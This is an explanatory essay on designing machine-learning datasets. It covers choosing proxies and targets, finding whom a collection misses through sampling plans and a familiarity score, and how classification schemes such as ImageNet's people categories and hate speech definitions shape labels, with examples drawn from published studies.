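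Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (September 2026) that privacy rules, AI risk frameworks and reporting guidelines still leave the choice of proxy largely unexamined. They also claim that the cost model would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is a good measure of how much care people use. However, Jacobs and Wallach apply validity tests to the same model and repeatedly find the fault. For example, patients with equal predicted costs did not have equal health.

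Both can be right, because the result depends on the objective the tester starts from. Cost passes if the objective is "predict use of care" and fails if it is "find the patients who need the most help". This is a strong reason to write the objective down before anyone chooses a target.

### Four questions to ask before collecting

A definition of success should describe something that happens to people, without mentioning data. For the care programme, success might mean that a patient with badly controlled diabetes sees a nurse before needing an ambulance. For the phone-call firm, it means that a caller in danger speaks to the crisis team during the call.

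It helps to write out the whole chain of proxies, as Passi and Barocas did for CarCorp. The firm's chain would start with whether the caller is in danger. The first substitute is whether a counsellor on the line would transfer the caller. The next is whether a person with helpline experience, listening to a recording, says they would, and the last is whether two out of three such people say so. Each step is open to challenge. An annotator, for instance, can't ask the caller a question and hear the answer, as a counsellor on a live call can.

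A team can test a proxy with the comparison that exposed the problem with the cost model, checking whether people with the same value on the proxy are alike on the construct. Before collection there may be no data to compare, but the team can still ask who would score low for the wrong reason. Adebamowo and colleagues suggest asking whether a proxy could reflect "access, cost, referral, or workflow" instead of the intended clinical construct. Annotators might underrate the danger to a caller who jokes or who speaks English as a second language. The firm could check this in the pilot by having a counsellor talk to the callers at length and comparing the counsellor's judgement with the annotators' labels.

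The reviewer should know who gains from the chosen objective, though an objective isn't wrong just because someone profits from it. Passi and Barocas describe how some US colleges use predictions to decide on financial aid. A college can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller ones for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and collect an extra $240,000 in tuition over four years. Even if the predictions are excellent, the poor student loses the scholarship. In the firm's case, a manager whose bonus depends on complaint numbers would probably rather detect angry customers than people in crisis.

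### What teams do with their assumptions

Each step in such a chain is an assumption, and teams seem bad at keeping track of them. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who work on machine learning, mostly in wealthy countries. Few had a regular occasion to examine assumptions. They tended to do so when a result was surprising, for example when a model did better than expected. That habit would not have exposed the assumption in the cost model, whose accuracy was unremarkable.

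Teams also recorded assumptions haphazardly. Some interviewees' organisations kept a separate section for them in their documents, and others mentioned them in change logs. A couple of interviewees said that teams sometimes used "assumptions trackers", but another found that these tools mostly gathered short descriptions without the reasons. One technical lead described rewriting each assumption several times until it was short and clear, and then forgetting the original thought. People also read selectively, and one lead data scientist treated the safety reports that come with language models as "terms and conditions".

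Mothilal and colleagues propose writing each assumption next to the conclusion it supports, so that a reader can see which conclusion loses support if the assumption is false. They also sort assumptions by whether they concern what the goal means, whether an action is appropriate, or how the action will achieve the goal. The firm might write, "We assume that people with helpline experience can recognise danger from a recording. This supports our claim that the labels identify callers who need a transfer." This wording lets a clinical lead dispute the assumption, which would stay hidden if the firm wrote only "Annotators have helpline experience." Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the proposed format with a passage from the documentation of Google's PaLM 2 language model.

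### When there is no better measure

The objection is that most teams don't get to choose what to measure. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care, who mostly described making do with existing data. The interviewees weighed validity against predictive accuracy, simplicity, cost, and how easily the approach would transfer elsewhere. They were often flexible about validity and strict about accuracy. One would not go ahead with a project that scored below 0.7 on a common accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It is easier to set a minimum for accuracy because accuracy, unlike validity, comes as a single number.

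Sometimes collecting the better measure would burden other people too much. One interviewee, who worked on a maths tutoring platform, could have got better data by testing students more often but would not recommend it, because tests take time away from lessons. A team can still check a proxy against the better measure on a small scale. In another project, the same person estimated children's reading ability from their performance on an early lesson, and compared the estimates with proper test scores from the few schools that had them.

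Other definitions emerged only from working with the data. A data scientist working on animal health asked vets to define diabetes in dogs, and they couldn't do it in the abstract. Together they went through clinical notes, found animals that the current definition had put in the wrong group, and revised the definition 20 to 30 times. Another team built an essay-scoring tool and tuned it to the most prominent accuracy measure in the field. The model then almost never gave the top mark, which infuriated students who rewrote an essay 30 or more times to get it. A planning meeting probably would not have predicted this.

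Guerdan and colleagues conclude that researchers should support this kind of improvisation instead of replacing it with top-down planning. But their interviews also include a case where thinking earlier could have helped. One data scientist had a model that predicted coeliac disease with good accuracy, then realised it had learned only from patients who already looked ill enough for a doctor to order the test. The team had planned to use it on everyone who came to the clinic. The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. The team found no way round it and dropped the project. They could have found the problem before building a model by asking how patients come to be tested.

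A team whose only available proxy is poor can still make a narrower claim. Adebamowo and colleagues recommend this for research whose data can't support its conclusions, and reserve rejection for cases that no restriction can fix. A hospital that has only cost data could say that its score ranks patients by expected spending, and let doctors decide how well that reflects need. Better proxies have flaws too. The number of chronic conditions was a much better target than cost, but records include only diagnosed conditions, so the count probably still understates the illness of people who rarely see a doctor.

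A written objective can be just as wrong as an unwritten one. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools. A reviewer from the industry would very likely have approved the objective. But Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to the choice of cost because they knew exactly what the developers had trained the model to predict. Researchers who study commercial algorithms from outside usually have to guess.

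## How can a team find out whom or what its collection will miss?

The coeliac disease model had a reasonable target, but its data came only from patients whom a doctor had already decided to test. A team can look for this kind of gap before it collects anything by choosing a person who ought to be in the data and listing what has to happen before that person's record exists.

To end up in the phone-call firm's dataset, a person in danger has to own a phone, choose this line, speak a language the staff speak, stay on through the message that asks for permission, say yes, and say yes again the next day. Some people drop out at every step. A deaf person may never call, and someone whose violent partner is in the room may hang up at the word "recording". These people leave no recordings, so the firm can't find them by counting the recordings it has.

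The way a team collects data often determines whom it misses. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) mentions surveys that people with visual disabilities can't use, household surveys that leave out homeless people, and health studies with too few rural residents.

Weighting, or counting some records more heavily than others, is an unreliable way to correct the balance after collection if a group has very few records. Suppose 10% of the firm's callers are over 75, but only 2 of its 200 recordings come from them. Each of those recordings would have to count as ten, and a crackly line on one would distort half of what the system learns about everyone over 75. If the firm had no such recordings, it would have nothing to weight. *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting* (2025), a paper on digital currency with an annex on survey samples, adds that weighting can't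 correct for characteristics that nobody measured.

### How a convenience sample becomes permanent

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach, such as colleagues, students or the firm's own daytime customers. It works well for testing the recording software, but teams tend to keep using it for the real collection.

*Designing Data*, by Aspen Hopkins of MIT and colleagues at Apple, starts from 24 interviews, each about an hour long, with people at a large technology company who had extensive experience of machine learning and data collection. They said collection is hard to launch because it needs a lot of tooling, so early effort goes into how to collect and structure the data, and much less into what to collect. Teams prototype with the people at hand, and the researchers conclude that convenience sampling becomes "canon".

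This could easily happen at the firm. Its engineers would write software that suits the sound quality of the daytime line, its annotators would learn from daytime calls, and a manager would report the first accuracy figure to the board. Adding helpline calls from three in the morning would then break the software, confuse the annotators and lower the figure, so everyone would have a reason to leave the sample unchanged.

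Release doesn't necessarily expose the gap either. One interviewee described users with problems as "invisible to the system because they didn't like using it".

### Writing down who should be there

The researchers built a dashboard to make teams think about this earlier. Before collection, team members describe themselves from menus that cover race, age, sex, gender identity and accessibility needs, and the dashboard lists the groups that nobody on the team belongs to. The team then answers an open question, "What's missing, in the context of your project?" Finally, it enters the dimensions along which it expects the data to vary and the share it expects in each category. During collection, the dashboard shows the actual shares over the expected ones, so the team can see gaps while it can still recruit.

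Hopkins and the others tried this on their own project, a model that uses a phone's motion sensor to work out which hand someone is texting with. Volunteers typed English phrases with each hand while walking, sitting, standing, or lying on their back, side or front. While answering the planning questions, the researchers realised that they could learn little about how people hold a phone from ordinary demographic categories. They added phone size, hand size, handedness and nail length, since long acrylic nails may change how a person types. They also thought of hand strength and dexterity, which would matter for people with arthritis, but measuring these required extra equipment, so they left it to be done later, before any public release.

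The first wave of volunteers was more skewed than the team had expected. Everyone worked for a large technology company, and nobody was over 38. Most described themselves as White, and none as Black or Indigenous. Later waves improved the spread of ages but only partly fixed the racial mix. The team ended up with 33 people, 1,455 typing sessions and more than 3.88 million sensor measurements.

The team had expected the same ratio of left-handers to right-handers as in the US population, and the data matched. It later decided that this expectation was wrong, because left-handers and right-handers probably type very differently and a model might need equal numbers of each to learn both.

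A sample that mirrors a population can differ considerably from one that covers every group well enough to learn from, so the team has to choose between them according to the use. The firm would need a random draw to find out how many of its callers are in danger, but that draw would include too few of those callers to teach a system to recognise them. The practitioners whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed judged a dataset's representativeness by its coverage of the situations in which a system must behave safely.

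A team can also miss groups of people if it sets targets for only one characteristic at a time. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) notes that survey designers can set quotas for single traits but lack a target for the combinations. Suppose the firm wants half its callers to be women and half to be under 50. If it records 100 younger men and 100 older women, it meets both quotas without recording any younger women or older men.

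The index builds on a measure that detects this, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population. If each of the four groups makes up 25% of callers, every group is off by 25 points, and the distance is half of 100, or 50%, meaning the firm would have to replace half its sample to match the population.

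### A score for unfamiliar data

A plan covers only the differences that somebody thought of. *Designing Data* therefore adds a check that measures how much a new sample resembles the data a model has already learned from. The check doesn't depend on anyone listing the differences in advance, but it needs some data and a model that is at least partly trained.

The researchers pass each training sample through the network and record the activations, the numbers that its units produce, in the last layer before the output. They compress these numbers by a standard method that keeps the directions in which the samples differ most. Then they fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the samples as a set of overlapping clouds of points:

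p(x | λ) = w₁ g(x | μ₁, C₁) + w₂ g(x | μ₂, C₂) + … + wₖ g(x | μₖ, Cₖ)

- x is one sample, in the form of its compressed activations.
- k is the number of clouds.
- μ is the centre of a cloud, and C, its covariance, describes how widely the cloud spreads and in which directions.
- g is the Gaussian density, the familiar bell curve extended to many dimensions. It is high near a cloud's centre and falls away quickly.
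- w is the weight of a cloud, roughly the share of the data it accounts for. The weights add up to 1.
- λ stands for all the centres, spreads and weights together.

The result, p, measures how dense the training data are around x. The familiarity score is the logarithm of p, so a lower score means a less familiar sample.

In an invented one-dimensional example, the data form two clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1. One is centred at 0 and holds 80% of the data, and the other is centred at 6 and holds 20%. A sample at 0 scores −1.1, a sample at 6 scores −2.5, and a sample at 3, between the clouds, scores −5.4. So a typical member of the smaller group is less familiar than a typical member of the larger one, and someone who fits neither group is much less familiar than either.

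The score measures how unfamiliar a sample is, but not why. When the researchers looked through the least familiar 0.1% of their data, they found many distorted recordings, including one in which a sensor had stopped partway and another in which somebody had probably dropped the phone. But they also found people who were rare in the data. Recordings from an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone scored as unfamiliar as extremely noisy ones.

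Automatically deleting the least familiar samples removed both kinds and helped the model less than deleting only those that a person had confirmed as noise. This seems to me the paper's most useful finding for anyone who cleans data, because a team that treats odd data as bad data will delete data from the groups it under-recruited.

The researchers also used the score to guide recruitment, looking for more women with large phones and small hands. In another experiment, they replaced some of the most familiar data with new data that resembled the least familiar. Accuracy rose sharply for the groups where the model had done worst and fell a little for some where it had done best.

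### What the phone experiment tested

The main experiment tested whether variety in the training data helps. For each category, such as age or activity, the researchers trained some models with one group left out and one model with every group included. All the models in a category used the same number of training samples and the same test data, so a larger dataset can't explain the differences between them.

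The models trained on every group almost always did best. The clearest failure was a model trained without data from a condition labelled "right-side-left", apparently lying on the right side and typing with the left hand. It did worse than random guessing on that condition. Leaving out an activity or an age group generally hurt performance more than leaving out a hand size, gender or race.

This is decent evidence that varied data worked better than equally large but narrower data on this task. It doesn't show that the planning questions produced the variety, because no comparison team collected data without the dashboard, and the people who used the dashboard had designed it. The researchers could only test the effect of leaving out groups they had recorded, so the experiment can't show what they lost by not measuring hand strength. They also split the data by typing trial rather than by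 person, so the same person's typing could appear in both training and test data. The models might do worse on people whose typing they weren't trained on.

### "Diverse" needs a definition

Many dataset makers call their data diverse, often without making clear what they mean. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as more diverse. The makers explicitly explained why they needed diverse data for only 52.9% of the datasets, and they seldom or never discussed the limits of their collection method for 74.8%.

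They argue that diversity is a construct, like need for care, so a team has to define it, choose indicators for it and test whether the indicators work. Otherwise two datasets can both offer "diverse weather" when one has nine weather categories and the other three. One collection of English-language tweets covered the US, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland, Canada and Australia because its makers could find local crowd workers there. It left out Botswana and Singapore, where people also speak English.

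Teams also confuse diversity with size. Another million daytime calls would not add any night callers to the firm's dataset. Zhao and colleagues' example is Segment Anything, a dataset of 11 million images. Its makers defined their indicators clearly, but they didn't publish the instructions they gave photographers, so readers can't tell whether the variety of objects was planned or resulted from the dataset's size. They also used software to infer each image's country from its caption, and such software can confuse the country of Georgia with the US state.

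Once a team has a definition, it can collect data again by the same method and check whether the mix stays the same, although the world may have changed in between. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) recommends repeating the labelling too, at another time or with different annotators. A team can also compare its dataset with an existing one on a published measure such as the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains.

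All this takes time, and Zhao and colleagues admit that it adds to documentation work that employers and journals already undervalue. It can also make collection harder to scale. Choosing a definition also means giving something up. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One said of races, places and times of day that "once you clamp on one, the other one goes away".

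### World Wide Dishes: collecting through people who know the place

Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, describe a food dataset that shows how much an outsider can miss. They wanted to record cuisines whose differences web data tend to obscure. For example, one earlier large dataset assigned a single dish called "pottage" to eight African countries, though each has its own version.

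World Wide Dishes followed about six months of preparation with a one-month main campaign in April 2024. The dataset then held 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages, and 372 images. More than 170 people took part, including "community ambassadors" who recruited contributors in regions where they had lived or kept close ties.

The ambassadors changed the plan before the campaign began. They asked for a website that would work on slow 2G phone networks, and 62% of contributors used a mobile device. Focus groups suggested recording details such as utensils and the time of day people eat a dish. The ambassadors also found that contributors could read the consent form approved by the university's ethics board but couldn't understand it. The organisers added a short version before it and explained terms such as "cookies".

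An ambassador noticed only during collection that the data included little from the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three major ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word. A count by country would have hidden this gap, because Nigeria led the project's public leaderboard with 103 dishes. The Philippines had 33 dishes on the same leaderboard, all from one contributor. Hall and colleagues conclude that knowing which cultures are under-represented is "almost impossible without extensive consultation".

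The project's appeals on social media brought in few dishes, so ambassadors turned to friends and family, producing a convenience sample with many starting points. The organisers had no money to pay contributors, and some ambassadors hesitated to ask people they knew to work for free. The team also deleted images with unclear licences, and fewer than half of the dishes have a picture.

### FHIBE: paying for consent

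Sony AI had more money to build FHIBE, a set of photographs for testing whether computer-vision systems work equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. FHIBE's terms forbid using it to train models, except for work on detecting or reducing bias.

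Outside companies recruited the people in the photographs. Before signing up, each person learned what the pay range was, that the images would be public, and that the risks included deepfakes. Sony required pay of at least the local minimum wage, and the median was 12 times that. People can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony then removes their images and tells every user of the dataset to delete the old version, though it can't undo software that others have already built with that version. Few teams know this much about pay. One person Zhao and colleagues interviewed couldn't get exact pay figures from a supplier because they were confidential.

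The FHIBE team collected 28,703 images for about $308,500, and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That is roughly $74 for each published image, not counting the time of 25 staff. GeoDE, a dataset that doesn't feature people, cost $1.08 an image. Much of the extra money went on images the FHIBE team couldn't use. They rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the specifications, and 5,855, a fifth of the total, for problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because they suspected that the sender wasn't the person in the picture.

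According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony also planned for a roughly even spread of people across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but didn't achieve it. Older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images and Europe 4.4%, while low-income countries supplied only 0.3%.

Some gaps followed from the rules, which required participants to pass a short English test and excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas. Other gaps probably came from the pay. Suppliers offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged others to submit strangers' photographs. The suspicious images more often showed older people and people with lighter skin, so removing those images widened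 the gaps that the higher pay was supposed to close.

The two projects made opposite choices about helping people sign up. Sony told its suppliers not to pay for referrals and to give only technical help with signing up, so that nobody would feel pressed to agree. The food project's ambassadors held office hours to help contributors with the form, and filled it in for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who had no internet access. Sony's rule guards against pressure but excludes people who can't fill in an English form alone. The ambassadors reached such people, but it is harder to refuse a friend. The phone-call firm faces the same choice with its partner helpline. A counsellor could probably persuade many callers to agree to a recording, but the callers might feel pressed, so it would be better for somebody else to ask them the next day.

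Requiring consent also reduces visual variety somewhat. FHIBE has a Vendi score, a measure of diversity, of 69.6. That is well above the 41.9 of an earlier consent-based dataset but below the 86.2 of COCO, a widely used dataset built without the subjects' consent. People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and centered in the frame, which Xiang and colleagues think probably helped many models score better on FHIBE than on web-scraped tests.

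### When the important difference is not on the list

Nearly everyone interviewed for *Designing Data* raised the same difficulty, which one put as "how do we know who and what is missing?" This is a serious objection to planning, because a team can fill in every expected share correctly and still leave out the characteristic that matters.

FHIBE's results support the objection. Models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns. The researchers traced the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group and suggest making the models robust to hairstyle, whereas a planner would naturally collect more pictures of women. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly. A team would be unlikely to predict either result in a planning meeting.

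The researchers could find these causes only because they had recorded hairstyles and facial hair. So one sensible response to the objection is to record more characteristics than the plan seems to need. But each extra detail about a person adds to what could leak. Sony asked about disability and pregnancy but made the questions optional and published only totals. The phone-call firm could safely record the hour of each call, the quality of the line and whether the caller used a mobile phone, but it should be more cautious about asking for a medical history.

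Artificial data won't fill a gap that the team hasn't noticed. One practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that when a team generates examples from a few real ones, the new examples cluster around the originals. The dataset looks larger, but it still gives the model few examples that fall between categories. Another practitioner used artificial scenarios to cover rare cases, which makes sense when engineers already know what those cases look like.

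Holding back part of the budget probably helps most. The phone-motion team found its missing age groups after the first wave, when it could still recruit. If the firm planned to pay for 2,000 recordings, it could buy 1,200, compare them with the plan, ask the helpline's counsellors which kinds of caller were missing, and spend the rest on those. It can also list the people it already knows it will miss, such as deaf people, callers who don't speak the staff's language and callers who hang up at the recording notice. Supervisors would then know that, for some of these people, the absence of an alert is no evidence of safety.

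## Where do the categories come from, and who could object to them?

Even if the phone-call firm records everyone it planned to, its annotators can only answer yes or no when asked whether they would transfer a caller to a crisis team. A frightened caller who is in no danger and a bored caller with a question about a bill both get a "no", so the labels don't distinguish them. The labels also don't show which calls the annotators struggled to decide. The model learns from every label as if it were a fact, and can't learn which decisions were close.

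Every classification scheme fixes which differences the data can show and forces borderline cases into one box or another. Ciston describes research by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada on outsourced labelling tasks in which most choices were either-or and workers were encouraged to ignore ambiguity. Ciston also mentions a comparison of national datasets about migrants, in which European countries recorded marital status and education in different levels of detail. If a form offers only "married" and "not married", nobody can use its data to count widows.

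### Three faults a category can have

Some categories don't match the world. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test image recognition. Even after a clean-up, it had overlapping categories for "professor" and "assistant professor", and two separate ones for "captain". It also had "president" and "ex-president", although the presidents in its photographs have since left office. A team can usually fix such categories by merging, splitting or redefining them.

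Other categories are real, but annotators can't identify them from the data. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that a photograph doesn't show whether someone is a philanthropist. The worst example is judging character from a face. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, repeat a warning that labelling people by their physical features could revive physiognomy, the long-discredited idea that looks reveal character. Sharper photographs and more careful annotators would not help. The team has to get the information another way, such as by asking the person, or drop the category.

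A category can also harm the people it names. Slurs are the obvious example. Yang and colleagues also flagged labels such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", which are not insults but can offend when applied inappropriately. The harm can be worse when the label is accurate. Prabhu and Birhane used a commercial face search engine to identify women in ImageNet photographs, and they point out that being identified this way is dangerous for a sex worker in a country where sex work is a crime.

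One category can have all three faults. Prabhu and Birhane found the category "bad person" in an image dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. People don't agree on who is a bad person, a photograph can't show whether someone is one, and the label is an insult.

### How ImageNet got its people

ImageNet's makers wanted pictures of the things that English nouns refer to, so they took their categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building in 1985. For each noun, software downloaded pictures from search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then picked out the ones that matched. According to Yang and colleagues, more than 50,000 workers took part. The finished dataset has 21,841 categories, 2,832 of them for people.

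In 2009 the team removed every category whose WordNet definition described it as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but some offensive categories were not marked that way in WordNet. The workers were in no position to object, because they saw one category at a time and their task was to click on the pictures that showed it.

Agreement between workers did not keep the dataset free of categories that a photograph can't show. Search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, and people tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows something. The pictures for "Bahamian" therefore mostly showed people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Testing a model would not have exposed the fault reliably. Yang and colleagues trained one on 143 of the people categories, and it was right 55.9% of the time overall but 89% of the time for "ancient",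 meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures in that category showed ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from photographs of people.

Yang and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create ImageNet, started to repair it in September 2018 and stopped downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen published a widely discussed critique of its people categories the same year. The repair had two stages:

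1. Twelve graduate students read all 2,832 people categories and flagged 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. These contained 600,040 images.
2. Online workers rated how easily they could picture each of the other 1,239, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team advised against training on any category that scored below 4, which ruled out another 1,081 and left 158.

The second test measured how easily people could imagine a category, as a proxy for whether they could recognise it in a photograph. The researchers themselves pointed out that the two differ. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, perhaps because people with daughters can picture them easily, but a photograph of a woman doesn't show whose daughter she is.

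The cleaned version replaced the old one on the project's website in March 2021. ImageNet (2021) reports 2,702 removed categories, but the new version has 2,674 fewer than the old one, which matches the count in the paper. Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 images from the removed categories were still in the dataset under other labels. Some pictures once labelled "cover girl" were now labelled "G-string", and "rapper" contained only Black men. Nobody had consulted the people in the photographs. Luccioni and Crawford also object that the team never defined "safe", so it is hard to tell for whom the remaining categories are safe.

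Few developers switched to the cleaned version. Of 65 ImageNet-trained models that Luccioni and Crawford surveyed in a popular software library, 20 were newer than the cleaned version, but only one used it.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

WordNet also supplied the labels for 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University had built from search-engine results. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, the dataset dated from 2006 and had more than 1,700 citations. Prabhu and Birhane audited it in 2020 and found nearly 2,000 images labelled with the N-word, labels such as "child molester", and photographs taken up women's skirts.

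Prabhu and Birhane had suggested that the dataset's creators review its people categories, as ImageNet's team had done. Instead, the creators withdrew the whole dataset on 29 June 2020 and asked everyone to delete their copies. They explained in a statement, reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), that the images were only 32 pixels square, too small for people to recognise easily, and that inspecting them by hand could not guarantee the removal of every offensive one. But people may keep using a dataset after its withdrawal, as they did with six datasets traced in a study that Ciston cites.

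Reading the labels before downloading any pictures would have taken much less time than checking the pictures afterward. Prabhu and Birhane put the dataset at about 76,000 categories and 79 million images. At five seconds per word, one person could read the whole list in about 106 hours, or less than three working weeks. Looking at every picture for one second each would take two and a half years without sleep. Reading the list would have caught the slurs, but an audit would still be needed to catch images like the voyeuristic photographs that Prabhu and Birhane found in ImageNet under innocent words like "bikini".

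### What 135 datasets mean by hate speech

Deciding what counts as hate speech is harder than removing slurs from a list of nouns. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) compared 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text in 36 languages. Of these, 71 use an earlier definition, 41 use their creators' own, and 23 include none. The definitions also differ in what they cover. About 60% specify the basis of the hatred, such as religion or sex, and 36% mention the speaker's intent.

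The datasets also differ in what annotators can record. The table shows what they could record about an insult aimed at Muslim women under each of the five main structures.

| Structure | Datasets | Possible record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 34 | "Hateful" | Who the target is and what kind of abuse it is |
| One label from several | 24 | "Religion" or "sex" | One of the two grounds |
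| Several labels at once | 4 | "Religion" and "sex" | How the labels relate to each other |
| A tree of questions | 54 | "Hateful", then "against a group", then the group | Anything that the opening yes-or-no question, which 43 of these datasets have, wrongly rejects |
| Separate questions side by side | 7 | Target, hostility and directness, each with its own answer | Less, but annotators have more to do |

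Wang and colleagues explain this variety with the sociologist Max Weber's concept of the ideal type, a simplified model that an observer builds to make sense of something complicated. An ideal type emphasizes the features the observer thinks matter and plays down the rest, so it isn't an average, and it depends on the observer's values and background.

Weber's own ideal types of social action show how a definition can miss cases. People may act out of calculation, conviction, emotion or habit. A politician might attack immigrants to win votes, and a believer might attack them out of religious conviction. An editor might lose their temper in a comment thread, and some communities make misogynistic jokes out of habit. A dataset maker thinking of the furious editor will look for slurs and threats. Antisemitic conspiracy theories about global control often contain neither, and Wang and colleagues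 think earlier datasets have overlooked this kind of hate.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no definition can capture all of hate speech, so researchers should state the value judgements behind theirs. Stating them is not enough to justify a definition, because Wang and colleagues also hold that a dataset's validity depends on how well it fits its purpose. A reviewer can check that fit. For example, the makers of 73 datasets found messages by searching for keywords, which may suit a tool that removes slurs but is a poor choice for one meant to find conspiracy theories. Wang and colleagues did not test whether datasets with openly stated values are better, so their recommendation rests on argument.

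### One message with two labels

The invented message "Men are pigs, and none of them should be allowed to teach children" would probably have different labels in two well-known English datasets, Dynamic and HateCheck. Dynamic contains messages that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors, and HateCheck contains short test cases. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) summarises the definitions behind both.

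| Step | Dynamic | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a target? | Vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against groups, which excludes men as such | Groups with protected characteristics, including sex |
| Does the message target such a group? | No | Yes |
| Is it abusive? | Yes | Yes |
| Label | Not hate | Hate |

If the message said "gay men", both definitions would count it as hate speech. The disagreement is about whether hate speech means abuse of people who already face discrimination, or abuse of anyone because of a characteristic such as sex. Collecting more messages can't settle that, so a team has to choose a definition. A platform that applies the same rule to everybody might choose differently from a charity that protects a minority. A developer who merges the two datasets without noticing the difference would teach a model that the same kind of message is both hateful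 and harmless.

Models transfer badly between such datasets. Paschalides and colleagues trained a small language model on each of three hate speech datasets. Each version scored between 0.80 and 0.82 out of 1 on data from its own dataset. The one trained on social media comments dropped to 0.43 on Dynamic and 0.27 on HateCheck. Different definitions can't fully explain the drop, because the datasets also differ in where their text comes from and who labelled it.

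Writing down a definition doesn't ensure that the labels follow it, either. Paschalides and colleagues tested whether giving models each dataset's definition would bring their answers closer to its labels. Agreement clearly improved in eight of 28 comparisons and clearly worsened in eight. The models may have misread the definitions, or the annotators may not have followed them.

There is some evidence that annotators strayed from their instructions in HateXplain, a dataset that sorts posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a model's predictions differed from 597 of 1,922 labels, and that two researchers reviewed those labels and found 335 problematic. Posts labelled "normal" contained abuse of people's identities, and the line between offensive and hateful was inconsistent. The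 researchers reviewed only those 597 labels, so there may be more errors among the others. HateXplain's makers never published their instructions to annotators, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the annotators broke the rules or followed unclear ones.

### Testing a scheme before collecting

A team can start testing its draft scheme without any data. HateCheck contains test cases for 29 abilities that a hate speech detector needs, such as telling hateful use of a slur from a group's own reclaimed use of it, or hate speech from a reply that quotes it to condemn it. A reviewer could write twenty similarly awkward cases in an afternoon and label them using the draft scheme. If two people who know the rules well label the same case differently, the rules need work. This is also a good time to check every category for the three faults and to write down where the list came from.

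The team should then run a pilot like the firm's and keep every annotator's label. If the firm had stored only the majority label, the nine calls on which its annotators split would have looked as clear as the other eleven. The makers of 48 of the 135 hate speech datasets settled disagreements by majority vote, and the makers of another nine discarded the disputed items. Wang and colleagues object that a majority vote hides the reason for a disagreement, and that discarding disputed items removes the ambiguous cases a model will encounter in use.

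How a team should handle disagreement depends on its aim. Wang and colleagues draw on a distinction by Paul Röttger and others between prescriptive datasets, which apply one rule consistently, and descriptive ones, which record the range of people's opinions. In a descriptive dataset, disagreement is part of the result, and a single final label would erase it. The firm wants a prescriptive dataset because a supervisor needs to know whether to join a call, so it should treat disagreement as a possible fault in its instructions and discuss with the annotators the calls they labeled differently. The teams behind 24 hate speech datasets held such meetings, but only ten mention improving their guidelines as a result.

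Annotators also need a way to reject the categories on offer. One hate speech dataset allowed the answer "unclear", and Yang and colleagues let their workers answer "unsure" about a person's gender. But "unsure" covered both photographs too ambiguous to judge and people whose appearance fits neither "male" nor "female". A better photograph might help in the first case, but the second needs another category. It is therefore better to offer "I can't tell" and "none of these" separately, with a space for the reason. These answers also have to remain in the data after later processing. Paschalides and colleagues, who needed clear yes-or-no labels for their tests, left out every comment without a majority for "yes" or "no".

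A small pilot can miss a gap in the scheme. Suppose 2% of the firm's calls fit neither answer, such as calls from a neighbour worried about somebody else. A random sample of 20 calls has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). With 150 calls, the chance falls to about 5%. So the "none of these" option should stay after the pilot, and somebody should read the reasons given for choosing it every week or so.

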